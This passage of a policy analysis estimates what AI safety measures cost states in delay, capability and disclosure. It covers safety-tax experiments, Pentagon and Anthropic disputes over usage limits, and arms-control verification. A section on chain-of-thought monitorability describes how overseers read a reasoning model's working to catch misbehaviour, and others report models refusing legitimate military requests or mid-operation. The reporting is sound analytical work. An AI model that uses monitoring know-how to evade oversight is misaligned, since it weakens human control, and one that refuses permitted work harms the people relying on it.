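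Few safety measures stop a country's progress altogether. Gan shows that in the simple version, a leader that slows down stays ahead for good as long as it progresses at least as fast as the trailing state does through its own research. In the example above, a leader at half speed still gains 8.3 units a month, against 3.4 from the trailing state's own research. But the gap narrows towards 37 units, and the catch-up time falls towards seven months. After six months at half speed, the catch-up time has fallen from twelve months to 9.6.

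A short halt does less lasting harm. When the leader returns to full speed, the trailing state has less to copy, so the gap widens again. In the example, the leader regains half of its lost lead in about five months. This recovery depends entirely on the assumption that copying slows as the gap narrows. A rival that steals a whole model at once would not fit the formula.

### Speed at the Pentagon

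The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has decided that delay is usually the greater danger. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in a memo of 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimated neither risk. The memo directs officials to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

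Because the 30 days start at public release, a safety measure that delays the release by a month can also delay the armed forces by a month without making the department miss its target. The state avoids this delay only where an agency has the model beforehand. Early access would also let testers finish eight weeks of tests by the 30-day deadline, if they received the model 26 days before the public. A channel for early access already exists. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

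Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, so an estimate of the delay from a military safety test should account for whether the test is required by statute or only by department policy.

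Autonomous weapons have had their own waiver for longer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve many such weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. Waiting for the first approval delays every later step, but the second review can overlap with final testing if officials start early. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks, and the directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools.

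Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A spokesperson told the same outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. By that account the review had caused no delay, though designers may have kept a human operator in some weapons to avoid it, which would have reduced those weapons' capability. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

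Allowing officials to waive a review reduces the harm from delay by more than the frequency of waivers suggests. If a review adds four months and officials waive it one time in four, the average delay falls only to three months, but officials will tend to use the waiver when delay would do the most harm. They will also be fielding a weapon without review when they are most likely to use that weapon.

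### A federal test with a deadline

For civilian models, OpenAI has proposed a mandatory test whose delay would be limited by a deadline set in law. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

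Suppose the deadline is 45 days and the developer needs 30 days to prepare the release anyway. A test that takes 40 days delays the release by 10 days. A test that would take 70 days delays it by 15, because the developer can go ahead on day 45 without the result. The required delay can never exceed 15 days, which makes the measure easy to plan around.

The same feature makes the test weak if CAISI is understaffed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, since the centre would have to keep pace with every frontier release. Anthropic has proposed a test that the government could use to block or reverse a deployment. The delay from this test has no fixed upper limit, because a model that fails has to wait until its developer fixes it.

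OpenAI's deadline would limit delays to public release more than delays to the government's own use. The same proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI took 70 days to evaluate a model, the public could have it on day 45, but agencies would have to wait until day 70 unless another recognised evaluator finished sooner. Compared with a start on day 30, the developer would lose 15 days and the agencies 40.

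## Estimating the lost capability

A system can arrive on schedule and still do less than it would have done without the safety measure. It may do a task worse, for example by solving fewer of its users' engineering problems. It may not do the task at all, because the model refuses or the developer's contract forbids it. Or it may do the task just as well but more slowly, or only with a person approving each step.

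Slower work can amount to a ban, even though the state already has the system and isn't waiting for it. If an officer needs two minutes to approve each shot and an incoming missile leaves 90 seconds to respond, the system is useless for missile defence.

### Comparing a model with itself

Testers can measure the loss by giving the same tasks to two versions of one model, with and without the safety measure, and keeping the instructions, tools and time limits the same. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before they answer), defines the change as

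Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, θ for its parameters afterwards, and J for its score on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax. If Δ is zero or positive, as sometimes happens, there is no tax. Comparing two different models is much less informative, because they also differ in size, training data and age.

The tasks used to measure the loss should come from the state's own work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, pointed out that public language tests did not reflect how customers used the model. They probably reflect an army's uses even less well. Suppose safety training lowers a model's success rate by 2 percentage points in translation and by 10 in analysing malicious software. A foreign ministry that uses the model nine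 times in ten for translation and otherwise for analysing malicious software would lose 2.8 points on average, while a cyber command with the opposite mix would lose 9.2.

To measure refusals, testers count how many legitimate requests each version turns down. Here too they need requests from the state's own staff, because military work often resembles what safeguards exist to stop. An analyst who takes apart a foreign computer virus asks many of the same questions as someone writing one, and a test built from everyday questions would miss those refusals. Testing the consumer product could overstate refusals, since a government may get a different version. For example, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all consented to drop their normal consumer safeguards when the Pentagon uses their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

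To measure lost speed, testers should time the whole task, including any waiting for people. Suppose an AI agent finishes a job in ten minutes on its own, and the safer version stops three times for approvals that each take an officer five minutes. The job now takes 25 minutes. It also uses 15 minutes of the officer's time, so one officer can oversee only four jobs an hour, and adding chips doesn't raise that limit.

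The hardest part may be getting a version of the model without the safety measure. A ministry can switch off a filter that it runs itself. But if the measure is part of the model's training, only the developer has the earlier version, so the ministry has to borrow it or rely on the developer's tests.

If a state uses extra computing power to recover lost performance, the estimator should count either the extra computing power or the lost performance, but not both.

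### What safety training has cost

OpenAI's fix for InstructGPT recovered most of the lost test scores without making people like the model's answers any less. An estimate made before the fix would have overstated the lasting loss of capability.

Researchers later found much larger losses in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it separately on two sets of 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. Each SafeChain example contains a long chain of reasoning before the refusal, while each DirectRefusal example contains a short stock thought and a flat refusal. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), very hard science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also measured how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000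 harmful questions.

| Version of the model (all figures in %) | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain training added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal training added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

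DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at mathematics and science than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by about seven points. The loss was greater on harder problems. With SafeChain, the model solved a quarter fewer of the AIME24 competition problems than before, but only about a twentieth fewer of the MATH500 problems. This difference matters to a state that wants AI mainly for its hardest problems, although AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 30% is only three questions.

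The results also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a second model, DeepSeek32B, by only one point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that crude safety training can do a lot of damage to a model's reasoning, which is a reason to test for it. They also conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers teach a model to reason first and add safety training afterwards, which is too strong for what they tested. Their DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, while OpenAI spent months on InstructGPT. SafeChain had also reported that its examples improved some reasoning scores.

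Several teams have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off, but DirectRefusal's very short examples did the most damage, so length is probably not the only factor. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples do less harm when they resemble the model's own writing. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for responses that pass predefined checks.

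These repairs help, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the methods it reviewed still left a small loss. Model merging, which blends the parameters of different versions of a model, performed best in one comparison. An estimator could reasonably start by assuming that a careful developer loses a few points or less. But the experiments above used mathematics, science and general language tests, so a ministry should use the same method to measure performance on its own tasks.

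### Keeping the reasoning readable

People or a second model can check a reasoning model for misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. Keeping that working informative can reduce the model's performance. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained a family of models whose initial training computing varied by up to a hundredfold, and ran each with more and less reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. However, it scored slightly lower in mathematics, science and coding, and used more computing for each answer. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

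The researchers did not count the extra running time. If the smaller model writes twice as fast as the larger one but needs six times as many words, each answer takes three times as long. That delay would be noticeable to a crew defending a ship but not to an analyst who wants a report by morning.

The lost performance could also be larger than in these tests. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The test questions resembled the training material, so a state that uses AI on unfamiliar problems should repeat the comparison on those.

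There may be a way to get readable reasoning with less overhead. OpenAI found that overseers could detect more by asking the model follow-up questions after it answered, such as whether it had done anything suspicious. They need to ask only in cases that look doubtful, so most work can go ahead at full speed. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

### Small losses over many steps

Many military tasks have a long series of steps, and one failure can ruin the whole task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A loss of one percentage point per step therefore raises the failure rate from 18% to 33%. For a 100-step task, the same loss cuts the success rate from 37% to 13%.

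An office can usually run a failed task again the next day, but in a conflict a failed attempt may warn the enemy or use up a weapon, and there may be no second opportunity.

The calculation assumes that one failure does not make another more likely and that nobody corrects mistakes. If the model fixes half of its errors, the success rates for 20 steps rise to 90% and 82%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.

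The loss also depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose the safer model's extra failures are all refusals, at a rate of one per 100 steps, or one for every five tasks. Success drops from 82% to about 65% if each refusal falls in a different task, but only to 78% if they come four to a task, because they then spoil only one task in 20. Commanders can also learn which tasks the model refuses and use something else for those, which they cannot do with random errors.

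To have an 80% chance of telling a 98% success rate on single steps from a 99% one, a tester needs about 2,300 trials of each version. Testing complete 20-step tasks takes about 130 runs of each version, which is roughly as much work, but it also shows whether the model recovers from its mistakes.

### The W88 warhead

The United States made a choice of this kind about a nuclear weapon in 1983. A nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive packed around plutonium. If an accident sets off the explosive, it can scatter plutonium over about a hundred square kilometres, even without a nuclear explosion. A safer type, insensitive high explosive, had entered the American stockpile in 1979. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive type needs more than 1,200, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee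 report by a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell.

Pound for pound, the insensitive explosive has only about two thirds of the energy, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. Officials had to choose an explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident II submarine missile, which was to carry eight of them. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept one of three losses:

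- a modest cut in the power of each warhead
- a cut of perhaps 10% in the missile's range, so that submarines could reach fewer targets or would have less sea to operate in
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

Officials kept the conventional explosive. The Defense and Energy departments had agreed that year to use insensitive explosive in new weapons, except where operational requirements called for something smaller and lighter. Officials also judged that the safer explosive would improve safety very little, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

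By 1990 the Drell panel was less sure about the 1983 decision. The W88s sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, and the motor's fuel could itself detonate. An accident while a crane was loading the missile might set off the warheads' explosive. A safer fuel in that motor would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. The panel did not call the decision wrong, because nobody had good enough data on the chance of such an accident. It asked for that data and a national review.

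The expected loss of capability had also shrunk, because the panel thought arms treaties would reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile with the safer explosive and fuel could fly further than the existing design did with eight. If a treaty was going to remove the eighth warhead anyway, giving it up for safety would not reduce capability.

Crews could also attach the warheads after loading the missile into the submarine. A loading accident then could not set them off, and the missile would keep its full range and power. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a later paper from the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, reported that retirements and changes in handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. By then, Drell thought that redesigning the nuclear components was not worth the harm to reliability and arms control. An estimator should therefore work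 out what other ways of getting the same safety would require before concluding that a state must give up capability for it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon counted a supplier's usage limits as lost capability. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company had a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

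SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond. Speaking to Breaking Defense, he described a drone swarm attacking a base too fast for people to react. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases like these, but that nobody could predict everything the armed forces might need AI for over the next 20 years. He also wanted a supplier that would not back out halfway, since China could build similar weapons. In Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic deal culture clash*, he complained that the terms of service ruled out even planning a strike.

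In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would put troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. As far as Anthropic knew, neither limit had held back military use of Claude. The statement also lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint, though Michael may have meant older terms.

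The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what they said to each other. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who say Amodei told officials to check with Anthropic during a missile attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence.

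The disagreement was mainly about future uses. Michael spoke of autonomous weapons that would be real "someday", and Anthropic said its limits did not affect any existing use of Claude. If the models were too unreliable for such weapons in 2026, the ban on using them there took almost no capability away from the Pentagon that year. The loss would grow once the models became reliable enough, if the ban was still in force.

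Amodei said Anthropic already supported 98–99% of potential uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. That figure doesn't account for how important each use is. Suppose the Pentagon has 100 possible uses for a model and Anthropic's limits rule out two. If all 100 are equally valuable, the Pentagon loses 2% of the total value. If each forbidden use is worth ten of the others, it loses 17%.

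Dropping Claude also reduced the Pentagon's capability. In February a Pentagon official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Suppose a replacement allows every use but does each one 5% less well. The Pentagon gains by switching if Claude's limits reduce its capability by 17%, and loses if they reduce it by 2%. It could also have kept Claude for most work and used a model from Google, OpenAI or xAI, which had accepted its terms, for the uses Claude's limits forbade. The limits would then have reduced its capability only by the difference between the two models on those uses, though it would also have had the trouble of running two systems.

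The government answered that it could not depend on a model with any limits. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the armed forces needed "full access" to any model built into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

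The courts have disagreed about the risk. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) records that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

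Even if Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, the model might refuse to continue in the middle of an operation. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could measure this risk by running Claude and its possible replacements through the same simulated operations and counting how often each refuses. A model that refused one step in a thousand would halt about 2% of 20-step operations.

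## Estimating what outsiders learn

A safety test can finish on time, use few chips and leave the model as capable as before, but the people who run it can still learn a lot that a rival would like to know.

### Listing what a safety measure reveals

An estimator should first list everything outsiders would learn from the safety measure that they would not have learned at the baseline. Most of it falls under four headings.

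| Information | A measure that reveals it | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable the system is | A published test of hacking ability | Judge the gap and prepare defences | Until the next model |
| How the system was built | An audit of training code | Copy the method | Until the rival finds it, or a better one |
| Where the chips are | An inspection to count them | Plan a theft, sabotage or an attack | As long as the building is in use |
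| What the state intends | A notice of a six-week pause | Choose when to speed up | Until the plan changes |

Next to each item the estimator writes down who would learn it: a domestic agency, a private auditor, an ally, the public or the rival itself. Information that starts with an auditor can still end up with the rival, so each entry needs a rough calculation:

expected harm = chance that it reaches the rival × chance that the rival doesn't already know × harm if the rival learns it

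Suppose a private auditor reads a secret training method, with a 10% chance that it leaks and a 50% chance that the rival has already stolen or discovered it. The expected harm is 5% of the full harm, compared with 50% if the state published the method. If five auditors read it, each with a separate 10% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 41% and the expected harm is about 20%. The full harm is also limited, because if the rival would have found the method by itself in four months, a leak gives it only four months' extra use.

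Harmless facts can reveal sensitive information when combined. Someone who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they have been running can estimate the size of the model trained on them. Inspectors also see things nobody meant to show them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who come to confirm the amount of computing power in a data centre and learn what security systems it has. Verification, which means checking that another state is keeping to an agreement, could also uncover properties of a model that its own developer did not know about.

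### A cost the state cannot stop paying

If a state drops a safety measure, the chips go back to other work, the delay stops growing and the model can do the tasks it had refused. But outsiders keep what they have learned. A one-month trial of a monitoring system uses its chips for about a month, whereas a one-month trial of foreign inspections may reveal nearly as much as a permanent programme.

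How much a state loses through disclosure also depends on what others already know. A filter that takes up 1% of a state's inference chips does so whatever the rival knows. But publishing a training method may give away a great deal in January and nothing in June, if a company in a third country publishes the same method in May. An estimate of the loss therefore needs a date, and whoever makes it has to judge how much the rival's spies have already found.

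### How much inspection a state can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, when a deal would save both of them money. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look anywhere. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would see too much. The argument has six steps:

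1. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to prevent it. The second state will offer something in return for restraint only if it would probably catch cheating.
2. The chance of detection therefore has to reach a minimum. The minimum is higher if the first state can arm quickly or would gain a lot from doing so.
3. Spies and satellites sometimes reach the minimum by themselves, and the two states can then make a deal without inspections.
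4. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in. They may also see weak defences or other weapons, which would help their own state in a war or an arms race.
5. Inspection therefore has a maximum too. Beyond it, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal.
6. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection works. The states go on arming, although both would have been better off with a deal.

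An inequality gives the minimum. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state keeps to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λM − k

Here λ is the chance in each period that a secret programme succeeds, and τ is the chance in that period of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other state can offer for compliance, M is what the cheating state would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 10%, S = 40, M = 100 and k = 2, τ has to be at least 11%. If the cheating state can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 20%, τ has to be at least 31%.

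If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always make them thorough enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was. The obstacle is that inspections can also expose other secrets at the same site.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that ran his personal security to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An analyst who sees a state refuse an inspection should therefore consider what other secrets the inspection could expose.

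Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Inspections might have made such limits work, but Britain refused them for fear of revealing how small its military stocks were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union found a workable level of inspection for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate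 Military AI Risks* (2026), the sensor measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. American officials accepted this system knowing that it could miss some violations.

These cases fit the theory well, but the authors chose them, so they don't show how often fear of inspection prevents a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before the problem of sharing information safely arises. I find the theory most useful for testing a proposed agreement. An official can ask what detection rate the agreement needs, and what else inspectors would see in order to achieve that rate.

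### Inspecting AI

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to AI far more capable than people, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which covers technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need to see more when the forbidden use looks like the permitted one, and they see more secrets when the technology is closely tied to everything else a state does.

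AI does badly on both counts. The same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one, and they sit in the same buildings as the leading companies' most valuable secrets. Private ownership helps a little, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites with few military secrets. That advantage shrinks if the armed forces run their own systems in the same data centres.

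How much inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement forbids.

An agreement about where chips are located requires the least disclosure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. A chip could instead prove its location by how quickly it answers servers in known places, which might reveal only its general area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this timing check as not invasive, and video inspections as relatively invasive, but only during setup. The timing check relies on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

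A limit on large training runs requires inspectors to know how the chips have been used. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could repeat some of them and check that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Repeating a job exposes its code and data unless it happens in a data centre that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. Companies may also learn to spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and inspectors would then have to watch fairly small data centres too.

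Verifying a ban on some kinds of research requires the most access. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have to read code, interview researchers or work inside the laboratories, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier proposals did not assess how little computing power a violation can need before verification becomes infeasible. Negotiators need to know that threshold before they can say how much access to demand.

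In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six methods for overseeing the use of thousands of chips over several months. They think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, so using several would guard against the failure of any one.

| Method | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Unsolved problems; some chips may need replacing |
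| Taps on the network between chips | The data that chips exchange | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips work, plus any job that inspectors repeat | Unsolved problems; probably needs trusted data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee knows | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews with staff | Whatever an employee knows | Ready, but people can lie |
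| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

The methods ready today rely on people, and it is hard to limit what an employee tells an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes. They expect cheats to be able to evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

On-site inspection is ready too, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though it takes a lot of staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much broader access. Each state could request an inspection of any site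 in another, and the inspecting agency would have to protect confidential information. This resembles the access the United States decided it could not accept in the 1980s, and the confidentiality requirement would give little protection if some inspectors were spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a similar right to short-notice inspections, but Scher says no state has used it.

A sensor like the one at the missile factory would solve much of the problem, but no instrument can yet examine an AI model and report only whether it is dangerous. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, research into the inner workings of models is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

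### Publishing all the research

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes going much further than inspection. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. They would make AI research public throughout. As a METR employee explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher could see and run any experiment a researcher could run. Models' weights, customers' data and a few other sensitive things would stay secret.

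The employee supports this largely because of a recent attempt to do without it. METR had prepared a public report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. Its staff had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of the training process. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. If all research were public, outsiders would not need to know beforehand what to look for. Researchers at competing companies could point out breaches of even a loosely worded rule. A company would also find it harder to train hidden loyalties into a system that armed forces depend on.

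The AI Futures Project adds that publication discourages companies from racing to find better methods, since rivals would get them too. But it thinks total transparency makes more sense in a mutual deal than for the United States alone, because in a deal each state can check the other's conduct in return for giving up its secrets. For rules within the United States, the group therefore recommends publishing only safety research, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. It also says that how much to publish depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. If they would steal 60% of them, publication gives away only the other 40%.

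Total transparency would destroy valuable trade secrets held by some of the world's most powerful companies, and the METR employee accepts that the United States would also lose much of its lead. The employee expects governments to settle for more limited transparency that relies on outside auditors.

Publication could also help a state that cheats, because one with a hidden data centre could use everything the honest projects published and contribute nothing. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. This argument is good as long as a leading model needs a great many chips, but it weakens if the published methods keep reducing that number. Plan A puts the chance of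 anything like its proposal happening at 5–20%.

### How long a pause could hold

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a mutual pause in which each state spends resources to monitor the other. In the main example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one state secretly breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Gan chose these values for illustration.

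1. A state that breaks out gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and falls back to 1.0 if the other side catches it in time. Keeping the pause, at 2.5, is at least as good only if the chance of being caught is 32% or more.
2. That chance is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce and w is the window, the number of months in which a finding still comes in time. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032.
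3. Each state gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 times m, which means that m can be at most 0.056.
4. The two limits on m meet when the window is 6.9 months. The window shrinks as catch-up time falls during the pause, and it reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9.

After month 18.9, effective monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either state. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause is supportable through month 31.8. The game no longer applies at that point, although cooperation has not failed. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and by then too little of it remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states never agree to pause.

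A pause that is supportable in this sense can still fail. With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. The results depend on the follower having fewer chips than the leader. If the follower has as many chips but is still six months behind, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause is supportable at the original price.

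Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and says that the harm transparency does to a state's security lies outside the game. Adding that harm to the model shows how much it could matter. Suppose inspections harm a state by 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from the pause, as soon as they begin. The state suffers this harm whether or not it later cheats, so its temptation to cheat stays the same, but only 1.2 of the gain is left to cover monitoring. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 8.6, and the pause can be supported for about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the harm to either state reaches 0.64, or 43% of the gain, the states cannot agree to pause at all, because either can refuse.

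This addition probably understates the harm from disclosure because it treats it as a fixed loss. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the inspecting state may also use what it learns to attack or to race harder.

### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Information about capabilities can do harm even if nobody copies a method or attacks a data centre, because it changes how much risk each side will take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

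A small example shows how this can happen. Two states are building the same system. Each has a head start of 0 to 24 months, with every length equally likely. Full safety work takes 12 months, and each month a state skips adds one twelfth to the chance of disaster. Each state cares only about winning safely.

If neither state knows either head start, both do the full 12 months of safety work. Skipping one month would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, but it would add a disaster risk of about 8%, so the state's chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to 49.6%. If both head starts become public and one state is three months ahead, that state does only three months of safety work, because if it did more, the other state could win by doing less. The chance of disaster is then 75%. Averaged over all possible leads, making the head starts public raises the chance of disaster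 from zero to 42%.

A state that knows it is more than 12 months ahead can do all its safety work and still win. The danger comes when the race is close and everyone knows it.

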